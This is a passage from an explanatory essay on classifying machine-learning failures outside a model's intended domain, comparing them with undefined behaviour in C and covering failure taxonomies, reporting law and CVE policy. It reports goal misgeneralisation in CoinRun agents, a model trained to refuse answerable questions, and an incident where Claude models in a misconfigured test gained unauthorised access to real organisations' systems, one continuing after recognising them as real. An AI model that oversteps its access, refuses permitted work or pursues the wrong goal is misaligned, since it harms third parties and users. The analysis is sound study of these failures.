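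Leftover values can be recognisable. Microsoft's C compiler fills uninitialised memory with the repeated pattern CDCDCDCD, which experienced Windows programmers spot at once. A model's developer can similarly look for undertrained tokens by searching the embedding table for rows that have hardly changed since the start of training, or by counting how often each token occurs in the training text. Few other foreign inputs are this easy to list in advance, because the vocabulary is finite and the developer has all of it. Nobody could list every photograph that people might upload, for example.

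### How far the effects can spread

Undefined behaviour can have any effect, but a classifier given the cat can return only "melanoma" or "benign" with a probability. In its limited range of outputs, the result is more like an unspecified value in C. It differs from one because neither label is acceptable for the cat, while every permitted choice of an unspecified value is acceptable and a well-written program works with all of them.

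Uploading the cat also doesn't change the classifier's weights, so the next patient's mole gets the same label it would have had anyway. By contrast, a C program that stores a zero at position 42 of a five-number array may overwrite an unrelated variable and produce a wrong result much later, in a different part of the program.

Language models and agents come closer to C in this respect. A language model can return any text, and a strange passage early in a conversation can influence its later answers. An agent, a model that acts through tools, can cause any effect its tools allow. Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent that overloads a power grid because it confidently misjudges how much power a region has, and a cleaning robot that has never seen an office pet and tries to wash it with soap. The pet would still be wet after the robot moved on, and the robot's movements might look normal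 throughout, as they might if it were competently pursuing the wrong goal. An agent's tools still limit its effects, so an agent that can read a database but not write to it cannot delete records, however unfamiliar its input.

Training also resembles the compiler that deletes a check, because both optimise for the cases that count without regard to what happens in the others. The compiler can remove the overflow test because its result matters only in an excluded case. Similarly, training can give w₂ − w₁ any value because the difference never affects the error on the training examples.

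Compiler developers can prove that deleting a piece of code won't change how correct programs behave, but a developer who changes how a network is trained has to measure the effect, even on intended inputs such as ordinary moles.

### Unpredictable and unpromised

"Undefined" seems to be the wrong word for how models behave on inputs outside their intended domain, because that behaviour is often orderly. Kang and colleagues, for example, found that predictions drift towards a constant guess. Brightening images also lowers accuracy nearly uniformly.

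Much undefined behaviour in C is predictable, so "undefined" does not mean "unpredictable". On most platforms, signed integers wrap round when they overflow, and following a null pointer, an address that refers to nothing, stops the program. Some programmers follow a null pointer on purpose so that they can inspect the program's memory. ISO WG14 nevertheless warns programmers that a test on their own platform is no reason to rely on the result elsewhere. In the overflow check, for example, the programmer correctly predicted how the processor would behave, but the compiler removed the check anyway.

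A hospital can make the same mistake with a model. Suppose it tests the mole classifier on 500 photographs from a new phone that the manual excludes, and finds it as accurate as on the approved phones. This is good evidence about that network only. Six months later the developer retrains the classifier with a new seed, confirms that accuracy on approved phones is unchanged, and releases it as an update. Accuracy on the new phone may now be lower, as it was on pixelated images for some of the ResNet-50s. The developer had no reason to check, because the manual excludes that phone.

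A developer can also make a promise about an output without being able to predict it exactly. A language model that picks its words partly at random may phrase an answer differently every time, but its developer can still promise that the answer will always be in English. Users can rely on that promise despite the randomness.

Developers can turn undefined behaviour into something much like C's implementation-defined behaviour. The mole app's developer could do this by testing the app on the new phone, publishing the accuracy and repeating the test before each release. The C Rationale anticipates the same step by compiler writers, noting that an implementor may extend the language by defining officially undefined behaviour.

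### Whether the label excuses the developer

Even in C, programmers disagree about how much undefined behaviour lets a compiler do. The Rationale describes it as a licence "not to catch certain program errors that are difficult to diagnose". The article *undefined behavior in c is a reading error* (2021) calls this purpose modest and objects that the prevailing interpretation goes far beyond it and harms the language. Under that interpretation, a compiler may not only miss an overflow but also delete the programmer's own test for it. Defenders of the compilers answer that the deletion follows from the rules and that the code was already faulty.

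Both sides can agree that the standard only sets a minimum. ISO WG14 points out that it doesn't prevent a compiler from checking for errors. C is unsafe in practice because the makers of the most popular compilers, and most of their users, have preferred speed. Many compiler makers also avoid some optimisations the standard allows, because they expect users to object. Someone still decides what the software does in an undefined case, and it is reasonable to ask whether they decided well.

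The committee leaves cases undefined mainly because of the work needed to detect them, a reason that applies to some model failures more than others. Testing whether an image is entirely black takes one pass through the pixels, which is negligible next to running the classifier, so a developer can't justify omitting the test by saying it would have slowed the app down. A second network might detect a cat in a fraction of a second, but it would make mistakes. The Rationale's phrase "difficult to diagnose" fits this case well, though the difficulty is accuracy rather than time.

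The implicit contract also assumes that the programmer knows the terms and consents to them. C programmers at least have a chance of knowing them. *Undefined behaviour in C23*, a newsgroup post, refers to a published table of 221 numbered cases of undefined behaviour. It also criticises the need to study a 758-page standard to recognise them all, and by Keaton's rule there are further cases that the standard doesn't mention. No such table exists for the mole classifier. The nurse may never have seen the manual, and the patient, who bears the harm, has not agreed to the terms.

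The idea is even harder to apply to general-purpose language models. If a specification promises nothing about inputs it doesn't mention, then almost every answer such a model gives is undefined, including the correct ones, because its developer never listed the questions it can answer. Yet developers advertise these models for answering questions, and people pay for them to do so. A model that invents a bus timetable for 1931 breaks no written specification, but the user had some reason to expect either a real timetable or a statement that the model didn't have one.

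A stated limit protects the developer best when the user can act on it. If the mole app prompts for the patient's age and displays a warning that it hasn't been tested on teenagers, a nurse who continues with a sixteen-year-old knowingly takes on the risk. The result is just as undefined if the exclusion appears only on page 40 of the manual, but then the developer has done little to prevent the harm.

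## Cases that fit more than one description, or none

When the mole classifier labels a photograph of a cat "melanoma", all three descriptions apply. The software should have rejected the photograph, the picture contains no relevant evidence for the label, and the manual includes no guarantee about performance on cats. Other failures fit only one description, and a few fit none of them well.

### Three questions about one output

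The descriptions can all be true of the cat because they answer different questions:

- **Signal:** did the software explicitly signal that it was giving no answer?
- **Support:** does anything relevant in the input support the output?
- **Promise:** did the developer promise anything about inputs of this kind?

A nurse can check for a signal by looking at the screen, but judging support means comparing the output with the photograph, and finding out what was promised means reading the manual. The three answers vary independently. When the pale melanoma was labelled "benign", there was no signal, the photograph gave the label some support, and a promise covered the case. If a check wrongly rejects a clear photograph of an adult's mole, there is a signal, and the promise still applies.

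Engineers who treat the descriptions as rivals have a point, though, because each implies a different fault and remedy. If the cat is malformed input, the caller made the mistake and the developer should add a check. If the label is a baseless answer, the model is at fault and the developer should change the training. If the behaviour is undefined, the nurse relied on something nobody promised, and the clinic should use the app differently. A developer who can apply only one remedy has to choose. The descriptions also directly contradict each other, because under the first two the label is a failure, while on a strict reading of the third nothing has failed.

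The contradiction comes from using "failure" to mean a broken promise. The nurse can receive a useless diagnosis even if the developer broke no promise about cats. Choosing a description doesn't resolve the real disagreement over fault and remedy, because the nurse may have been careless, the check missing and the manual unclear, all in the same case.

### Sorting the five inputs

Suppose the upload software refuses files that aren't images but makes no other check, and the manual covers photographs of a single mole on an adult. The five inputs then sort as follows:

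| Input | Signal? | Support? | Promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) a PDF file | yes | no answer to support | disputed |
| (b) a black image from a failed upload | no | no | disputed |
| (c) a photograph of a cat | no | no | no |
| (d) a rash that is neither class | no | disputed | disputed |
| (e) a mole, from a camera absent from training | no | disputed | disputed |

The manual may specify an error message for a PDF even though it offers no diagnosis for one, just as Python's documentation specifies an error for an argument of the wrong type. The PDF is then outside the intended domain, but the developer has still promised a response to it. How to classify a failure on the PDF therefore depends on whether the developer promised only a diagnosis for intended inputs or also a defined response to others.

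The black image is disputed because the nurse followed the manual and photographed an adult's mole, but the app lost the picture. A promise covers this case if it is about what she photographs, but not if it is about the array that reaches the classifier. The wider reading is fairer to the nurse, who has no control over the upload, while the narrower one suits a company that sells only the classifier.

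A dark patch of the cat's fur may raise the melanoma score, but it doesn't support the label, because darkness is a warning sign only in a mole. The rash is harder to classify because it is skin, and the photograph may well support "this is not a melanoma" without supporting "this is a benign mole". If the developer had named the second class "not melanoma", the photograph would support the answer.

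The app's manual excludes rashes, but the person who uploaded the picture mistook the rash for a mole, and she may also have wanted the app to tell moles from other marks. So the developer's promise about rashes is disputed. If the advertisement says "check any spot on your skin", the developer has promised something about rashes despite the manual.

A classifier that relies on the mole's outline has as much evidence with the new camera as it had before. But when a ragged melanoma looks pale, its outline and color conflict, so the photograph partly supports each label. In the earlier two-feature example, the random starting weights determined which feature the classifier used. Whether the developer promised that the classifier would work with the new camera depends on whether the manual lists twelve phones or allows any smartphone.

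The developer can settle most disputes about promises in advance by writing the promises in more detail. The developer needs a dermatologist to help settle disputes about support, because those depend on which features are relevant.

### The dependability taxonomy

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines terms for failures of computing systems in general. A *failure* is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause of an error.

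The taxonomy separates signalled failures, which the system detects and warns the user about, from unsignalled ones. A warning when nothing has failed is a *false alarm*. The taxonomy also classifies failures by what goes wrong, whether or not they are signalled. In a *content failure* the information is wrong, and in a *timing failure* it arrives too early or too late. If both content and timing are wrong, the service either halts or becomes erratic.

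The label on the cat is an unsignalled content failure, and the rejection of a good photograph is a false alarm. The three descriptions do not cover timing failures, such as when a car recognises fog correctly but brakes two seconds late. They also do not cover a *degraded mode*, such as driving on slowly, which lies between answering and rejecting. Avižienis and colleagues also grade failures by severity. In a minor failure, the harm is about as great as the benefit of correct service, and in a catastrophic one it is orders of magnitude greater.

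The taxonomy defines failure relative to the system's function, meaning what the system is intended to do. The written specification describes that function but may itself contain faults, so a service can comply with it and still be unacceptable to its users. The invented bus timetable is therefore a failure, even though no document forbids it. The drawback is that people may disagree about what the function was, and Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

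The taxonomy does not distinguish outputs that the input supports from outputs that it doesn't. Suppose a classifier labels two melanomas "benign", one because the mole is pale and the other because the upload failed and the image is black. Both are unsignalled content failures, although only the image of the pale mole gave any support for the label. If the mole in the failed upload had been harmless, the same label would not count as a failure. The nearest concept is a *latent error*, an undetected wrong internal state, but only someone already asking whether the input supports the label would think to look for one.

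The definition of failure also requires a correct service to compare with. No label can be correct for the cat, so someone first has to decide that the correct service is to reject it.

### A correct answer outside the domain

Suppose the classifier correctly labels the sixteen-year-old's mole. It gave no signal, its answer had support, and the manual excludes teenagers. On the rejection view, this is still a failure, because an age check should have rejected the photograph. On the other two views, it is not a failure, although the nurse was relying on something the developer hadn't promised.

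Several hundred correct answers about teenagers would be a reason to extend the manual to them. A developer who only counts right answers would give the same credit to a lucky "benign" for a black image, even though several hundred of those would not be a reason to accept failed uploads.

### Gradual loss of accuracy

Suppose the manual allows any smartphone and states an accuracy of 95%. Over three years, phones change and accuracy falls to 85%. Out of 1,000 patients, 150 now receive a wrong label instead of 50, but nobody can tell which 100 errors are the extra ones. Each photograph shows a mole on an adult, and each label may rest on the mole's colour and outline.

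The three questions concern single inputs, so they do not cover this failure. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes it with averages. The generalisation error of a model f is the probability that f(x) differs from the true label when x comes from a given source. The *distributional error* is the rise in this probability when the inputs no longer come from the training source, here 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. Because it is a difference between two averages, it is not defined for a single photograph.

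Avižienis and colleagues call this a *dependability failure*, which occurs when a system fails more often or more severely than is acceptable. The developer has to state beforehand what failure rate is acceptable, and somebody has to keep collecting true diagnoses, or the drop from 95% to 85% will go unnoticed.

### An adversarial input that looks ordinary

An attacker changes the pixels in a photograph of a harmless mole too slightly for anyone to see, and the classifier returns "melanoma" with a confidence of 0.99. A dermatologist would call the altered image a good photograph of a mole. It also falls within the intended use stated in the manual, unless the developer excluded tampered images.

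Whether the label has support depends on who decides which features are relevant. The dermatologist sees nothing in the picture that suggests melanoma. But the altered pixels may form a pattern that accompanied melanomas in the training photographs. If so, the classifier used a feature that had been informative, as it did with the rulers.

Mohseni and colleagues class adversarial errors separately from generalisation and distributional errors, and note that engineers treat deliberate exploitation as a security issue rather than a safety one. The dependability taxonomy is more useful for assigning blame because, unlike the three descriptions, it assigns fault to two parties. It treats an attack as an external fault that normally succeeds only if the system already contains an internal one, called a *vulnerability*. The attacker is then responsible for the altered photograph, and the developer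 is responsible for a classifier that imperceptible changes can mislead.

### A question with a false premise

Suppose a user asks a language model when a village's tram line closed, but the village never had trams. If the model replies "1954", its answer has no basis and it gives no signal that anything is wrong. The request fits the format and breaks no rule, and the user's only error is believing that the tram line existed.

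The good reply is harder to classify than the bad one. AbstentionBench counts "The village never had a tram line" as an abstention, as it does asking what the dog weighs, but the reply is also a useful answer. The question about signal treats answering and signaling that there is no answer as alternatives, and this reply does both. A developer who scores it only as a rejection will give the same score to "I don't know", which is less helpful to someone planning a visit to the tram museum.

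### Competent behaviour towards the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied a failure in which the system appears to work normally. They used reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. In their version of the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

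The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still crossed the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation* because the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a different goal. In a capability failure, the agent would instead die or get stuck.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path, τ. One averages over possible reward functions R, and the other over fixed programs d that aren't optimising anything:

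p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d).

The weights η represent how plausible each reward function or program was beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new setting and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). Suppose a path to the right-hand end takes ten moves with four choices each. A program that moves at random follows this path with a probability of about one in a million. An agent whose goal is to reach the end might follow it half the time. Even if that goal has a weight of only 0.01, p_agt(τ) is at least 0.005, so a goal explains the path far better than random movement does.

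The CoinRun agent gives no signal. "Baseless" is the wrong word for its moves, because each jump responds to a real obstacle. "Undefined" fits better, because training never determined what the agent should do when the coin and the end of the level were in different places, but it would fit an agent that walked into a wall just as well. Langosco and colleagues argue that the difference between these two agents matters for safety, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad situations, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents. Classifying agents' failures requires a fourth question in addition to the three: what is the behaviour competent at?

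Sometimes nobody has decided what the right goal is. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That is a failure only if the developer wanted the agent to seek lines, and nothing in the training showed whether color or shape mattered.

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without any reward also generalised correctly. These remedies worked because the researchers knew which two things the training had confounded. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the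 top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to considerably enlarge the region where the cheese could appear before agents stopped using location as a guide.

Later evidence suggests that such goals follow a regular pattern even where training does not determine them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek one or two kinds of coloured shape in mazes, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, most of which it had never faced together. They modelled an agent's choices by giving each object a score and applying a softmax to the two scores in a pair to get the probability of choosing each object.

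If three objects have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent prefers the first to the second 73% of the time and to the third 88% of the time. No such scores would exist if it preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Scores fitted on three quarters of the data predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Goals from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage that didn't reward them.

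These were small networks in toy mazes, and their tendencies don't necessarily carry over from one set-up to another. Shape influenced these agents more than colour did, whereas the agent that chose the gem went by colour. Still, behaviour that no one guaranteed can be coherent enough to predict, and a developer who classifies it as "undefined" may not try to predict it.

### A refusal that is a failure

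In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model that fails by explicitly refusing to answer. They first taught a small model two patterns of behaviour, "Alice" and "Bob". Alice correctly answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses to answer those labelled B. Bob does the reverse. After this stage, the model behaved like each about half the time.

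The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Since Alice earns more reward on those questions, training shifted nearly all the weight to Alice. Accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, but accuracy on the same questions under label B fell from 40% to zero.

The refusals under label B are failures, because the user asked a reasonable question that the model could answer. A test that counts missing rejections would not detect these failures, because the refusals are clear signals. In a variant, the unhelpful behaviour was to give the letter after the correct one, and training under one label again lowered accuracy under the other. An answer produced by that rule depends on the right part of the input but is always wrong. It passes the test that checks for a basis by changing the question and observing the answer, so this test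 can't detect a systematic distortion.

Barzdukas and colleagues describe the construction as deliberately simple and don't expect natural failures to look much like it. It shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

### Whether competence fails along with alignment

The CoinRun failure would be less worrying if it happened only under small shifts from the training distribution. *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, an online discussion, conjectures that an agent in a situation too far from its training to be aligned (to pursue the goals its developers intended) won't act intelligently there either. If so, the worst failures far from the training distribution would be clumsy.

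The argument builds on a remark by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Training adjusts the parts of a model that affect its results on the training examples, so a part that never does anything during training can't have become intelligent. Competent but harmful behaviour must therefore come from parts that were active during training, but under different conditions.

The step from there to the conjecture is weak. One participant in the discussion accepts that any working machinery must have operated during training, but denies that it must serve the same goal afterwards. A new situation can differ from training in ways that affect the part of the network that selects a goal but not the parts that carry it out. In CoinRun, for example, moving the coin left the obstacles unchanged. Another objection is that alignment and ability each rely on regularities in the world, and the ones alignment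 relies on may fail sooner.

A defender of the conjecture can answer that a CoinRun level with a displaced coin isn't far from the training levels, and that the conjecture concerns inputs that are further away. It may well be true of those inputs, and it is consistent with the behaviour of Kang and colleagues' networks, which drifted towards a constant guess on very unfamiliar inputs. But then the conjecture gives no protection at moderate distances, where a model keeps its abilities but may no longer pursue the intended goal.

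The same discussion includes a proposal for a controlled shutdown. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress inputs and reconstruct them, measures how badly the current situation fits the training data, and a simple controller stops the machine when the mismatch exceeds a threshold. In the example, a factory robot opens an emergency exit, and the autoencoder reconstructs the daylight, sky and distant buildings so poorly that the robot halts. A critic replies that a new machine on the factory floor might compress well and still call for different behaviour. A coin in the middle of a level would probably also fail to trigger the shutdown, because every element of the picture is familiar.

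An agent can also reject goals instead of inputs. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose targets for themselves and use a separate estimator to reject bad ones, including "mis-generalized targets". The estimator has to estimate whether and how the agent can reach a target, so it too must generalise to the new setting.

### An agent in a misconfigured test

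According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left that access open. Anthropic found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed.

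The models were competent and pursued the goal that the test had set them, but they were mistaken about where they were. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agent had learned the wrong goal. Anthropic reports no sign of a model with a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. In the dependability taxonomy, the open connection is a *configuration fault*, a wrong setting made by people.

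At the start of each run, the input supported the models' actions, because the prompt said that everything they could reach was simulated. That support weakened as evidence accumulated that the systems were real, so an agent's behaviour can become baseless partway through a task. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected they were real but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, which is the only clear signal in the three incidents.

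The question about promises is hard to answer here, because the three organisations that bore the harm had agreed to nothing. The account also comes from the developer, Anthropic, which was discussing an independent review when it published. Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison between models, and concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed. Closing the connection would have prevented all three incidents, but it would not have changed how Opus 4.7 acts once it has identified a system as real.

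## How the classification changes what is reported

Developers usually summarise a model's failures as a rate. The description they choose determines which outcomes they count and what they divide by. Suppose a clinic records 1,000 uploads to the mole app, and a dermatologist later reviews them all:

| Upload | Right answer | Wrong answer | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inside the intended domain | 855 | 45 | 0 | 900 |
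| outside it | 0 | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The 100 uploads outside the app's intended domain are pictures of pets, pockets and rashes. The app labelled 40 of them confidently with no basis in the picture. We assume that the answers to the other 900 uploads all had some basis, including the 45 wrong ones.

### Three reports from one record

On the rejection view, the app should have rejected 100 uploads, but it missed 40 of them, so the developer reports a miss rate of 40%.

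On the baseless-answer view, the developer looks at the 940 answers the app delivered, of which 40 (4.3%) had no basis. Adding the 45 ordinary errors gives 85 (9.0%).

On the undefined-behaviour view, the developer reports 45 errors in the 900 uploads that the manual covers, an error rate of 5.0%. It reports the other 10% of uploads separately as *exposure*, meaning use for which it promised nothing.

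All of these figures are correct, but each is incomplete. The 40% miss rate leaves out the 45 patients who received a wrong diagnosis, and it doesn't depend on how common foreign uploads are. In a clinic with only 10 foreign uploads per 1,000, the app would miss 4, which is still 40%, although only 4 of the 994 answers it delivered (0.4%) would be baseless. The miss rate would also stay at 40% if the app had rejected 300 good photographs of moles, so the developer has to report false rejections as well, as benchmarks of abstention in language models do.

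The 4.3% figure doesn't show whether the app checks its input at all. If a clinic uploaded 900 photos of moles and 40 of cats, an app with no check would also give 40 baseless answers out of 940, or 4.3%.

The 5.0% error rate and the 10% exposure would be the same whether the app had rejected all 100 outside uploads or labelled them all "benign", so neither figure shows what happened to those uploads.

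A developer can also lower the 5.0% error rate without changing the app. Suppose 100 of the 900 covered photographs came from one old phone model and produced 25 of the 45 errors. If the developer removes that phone from the manual, the error rate falls to 20 in 800, or 2.5%. The exposure doubles to 20%, and the miss rate rises to 140 in 200, or 70%, because the app should now have rejected the old phone's photographs too. The share of delivered answers that are wrong or baseless stays at 9.0%, since every patient received the same answer as before. The 2.5% is misleading unless the developer publishes the exposure with it.

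The 9.0% figure is most useful to a nurse who wants to know how far to trust an answer on her screen, and the 40% figure to an engineer working on the check. The developer can meet both needs by publishing the counts in the table.

### How documents draw the line

The split into 900 and 100 depends on what the developer wrote about the app. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card*, a short document that accompanies a model and lists its intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses. Their sample card for a classifier that detects smiles in photographs listed finding smiling photographs as an intended use and ruled out judging emotions, because the training labels recorded only how faces looked. Whether a photograph is in scope therefore depends on the use the person has in mind, which can't be determined from the pixels.

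OpenAI's 2019 model card for GPT-2, an early language model, excluded every use that required the generated text to be true. Under that exclusion, an invented bus timetable counts as exposure, not an error.

Developers of current language models publish longer *system cards*, which consist mostly of test results, such as those on dangerous capabilities. They generally put limits on use in a separate policy, which forbids harmful uses but doesn't list the questions the model answers badly. A reader may find a benchmark error rate in a system card without learning which everyday questions it applies to.

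### Intended purpose in European law

The EU AI Act legally defines these ideas. A system's *intended purpose* is the use that its provider (the company that develops it or markets it under its own name) specifies in the instructions for use, technical documentation, and promotional material, including the context and conditions of use. An advertisement that says "check any spot on your skin" could therefore bring rashes into the intended purpose, even if the instructions for use exclude them. *Instructions for use* are the information a provider gives a deployer, such as a clinic, about the system's purpose and proper use.

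The Act also defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of intended use. This leaves a developer less freedom than the C standard gives a compiler writer. A nurse will predictably mistake some rashes for moles, and a developer who has seen a record in which 100 of 1,000 uploads fell outside the intended domain cannot plausibly call such uploads unforeseeable.

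Most of these duties do not apply yet because amendments known as the AI Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products already covered by product-safety law. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so the later date would normally apply to a mole app that diagnoses melanoma.

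Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report *serious incidents* to national authorities. According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, the draft guidance on this duty counts an incident as serious if the system has caused or could cause death or serious harm to a person, irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or major damage to property or the environment. This list is based on harm, so it includes none of the three descriptions of failure. A cat labelled "melanoma" would usually harm nobody, but the pale melanoma labelled "benign" could lead to a death, even if the developer broke no promise.

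The starting date for Article 73 is less clear. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives August 2026, but it predates the amendments. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments postpone most high-risk duties in Chapter III, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Chapter III also contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so providers may have little to report before the postponed dates. Powerful general-purpose models come under Article 55 instead, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

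### Intended use of medical devices

EU medical-device law had a similar definition before the AI Act. A device's intended purpose depends on its label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation (the manufacturer's assessment of the medical evidence). In the United States, regulators look at the *objective intent* of those responsible for the device, which they can infer from advertisements or the way a company sells the device. In both systems, a use that the manual excludes may still count as intended if the company promotes it elsewhere.

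The EU definition of an *incident* with a medical device includes malfunctions, user errors caused by the device's design, and inadequate information from the manufacturer. Suppose a nurse photographs a sixteen-year-old's mole for an AI model to assess, having missed the exclusion of teenagers on page 40 of the instructions. On the undefined-behaviour view, the developer has nothing to report, but under device law the hidden exclusion could itself be the incident.

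A missed melanoma would be reported to the authorities under medical device law. For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports only of incidents that involve fundamental rights.

### The same event as a security flaw

Security teams have their own reporting system, built around attackers. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues tried to put attacks and accidents into one list for Microsoft in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019). They named 11 intentional failures, which an attacker causes, and six unintentional ones, in which a system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". They reported that Microsoft's security responders had a standard process for classifying flaws in machine-learning systems, and that its engineers had to consider possible threats before releasing such a system.

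A photograph from a new phone fits their category of distributional shift or, if the phone changes the brightness, common corruption. The cat photograph doesn't clearly fit any category. The closest is incomplete testing, which means that nobody tested the system in the conditions where it has to work. Their example is a stop sign that the wind has knocked down. A car that detects no standing sign there is correct but may still drive into traffic. Since these categories mostly describe causes, filing the cat photograph under incomplete testing does not record whether the app should have rejected it.

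The rejection view has a close counterpart in the public catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. The entry *CWE-20* defines improper input validation as a product's failure to check properly that its input has the properties needed to process it safely and correctly. In one example, someone enters "boat" in a form that expects a colour. The word passes a format check because it consists of ordinary letters, but it isn't a colour. Accepting a picture of a cat among pictures of moles is the same mistake. MITRE lists AI as a technology in which the weakness is often prevalent.

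MITRE's advice to accept only input that strictly conforms to a specification is harder to apply to AI models, because a programmer can list the permitted colours but not the permitted photographs of moles. An AI example in the entry also involves a format error. A tool for managing language models failed to validate the format of a digest, a code that identifies a file, and attackers could use this to reach other files.

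MITRE also discourages people from filing real vulnerabilities under CWE-20, because reporters often choose it when they know little about the cause. It suggests more specific entries, including ones for input of the wrong type, such as the PDF, and input with faulty syntax, but none covers what a picture shows. Cisco describes a separate entry, CWE-1039, for recognition systems that handle adversarial changes to their input badly. That entry fits the mole photograph whose pixels an attacker altered, but not a cat photograph that a nurse uploaded by accident.

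### When an AI flaw receives an identifier

A CWE entry describes a type of mistake. A particular flaw in a particular product can receive a CVE identifier, which lets security teams refer to it by the same number. Several hundred organisations, many of them software suppliers, assign these identifiers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). Under these rules, a flaw is a vulnerability only if someone can exploit it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or if it allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy.

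The cat does not qualify, because the nurse attacked nothing and gained nothing. A PDF that an attacker built to crash the app qualifies because it makes the app unavailable. The altered mole photograph is harder to decide. An attacker exploited the classifier, and the false diagnosis arguably harms the integrity of the patient's record.

Several of the rules bear on such cases:

- The assigning organisation may not decide solely on the ground that a product uses AI.
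- If it cannot decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign an identifier.
- A way round an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.
- A physical attack should count only if the product has a feature, claim or policy that defends against it.

Under the rule on imperfect detection, the 40 foreign uploads that passed the app's check would probably not count as a vulnerability, even if an attacker had chosen them. A learned check always misses some inputs, although one could argue that missing 40% makes it ineffective. The rule on physical attacks resembles the undefined-behaviour view, because the same event becomes a vulnerability once the supplier has promised protection. The CVE Program has also advised against assigning an identifier when only an unsupported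 installation would expose the flaw, the security equivalent of "out of scope".

Developers mostly want to keep model behaviour out of the CVE system. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions), hallucinations and policy bypasses from its CVE policy, and asks people to report them through separate safety channels. A CVE Program working group drafting guidance on AI told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves.

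NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the fullest argument against assigning CVEs to models. It argues that when an altered image fools a classifier, the model "applies its parameters as trained", so any flaw is in the application that failed to detect the image. A CVE for the model would also be of little use, because most models are open to the same attacks and customers would have nothing specific to fix. The paper makes an exception for models with deliberately planted hidden behaviour, because customers can identify and replace the affected file.

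The point about fixing is stronger. If a model counted as working correctly whenever it applied its weights, no model could fail, because every output follows from the weights. NVIDIA also sells AI hardware and software, so it benefits if customers blame the application.

In 2019, Siva Kumar and colleagues divided failures by whether someone caused them on purpose. OpenAI, however, puts deliberate jailbreaks in the same reporting channel as accidental hallucinations. In practice, the distinction is now between software faults, which receive identifiers, and model behaviour, which generally doesn't.

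Contrary to NVIDIA's position, *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues that existing databases suit static flaws in code but miss those that emerge from a model's behaviour or training data, and it calls for a global database of AI vulnerabilities. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) propose a separate disclosure process for flaws in machine learning, partly because a report about a model has to meet a standard of statistical validity.

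Suppose the developer promises 95% accuracy, and a clinic finds that the app got 3 of 20 moles wrong. An app with 95% accuracy would make at least that many errors about 8% of the time by chance. If the clinic instead finds 15 errors in 100 moles, the error rate is the same, but the probability of at least that many errors is only about 1 in 7,000. Both figures assume that the clinic chose the moles at random from those the promise covers. If it sent in only the photographs that looked suspicious, even 15 errors would be weak evidence that the app fell short of the promise.

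### Whether "out of scope" blames the user

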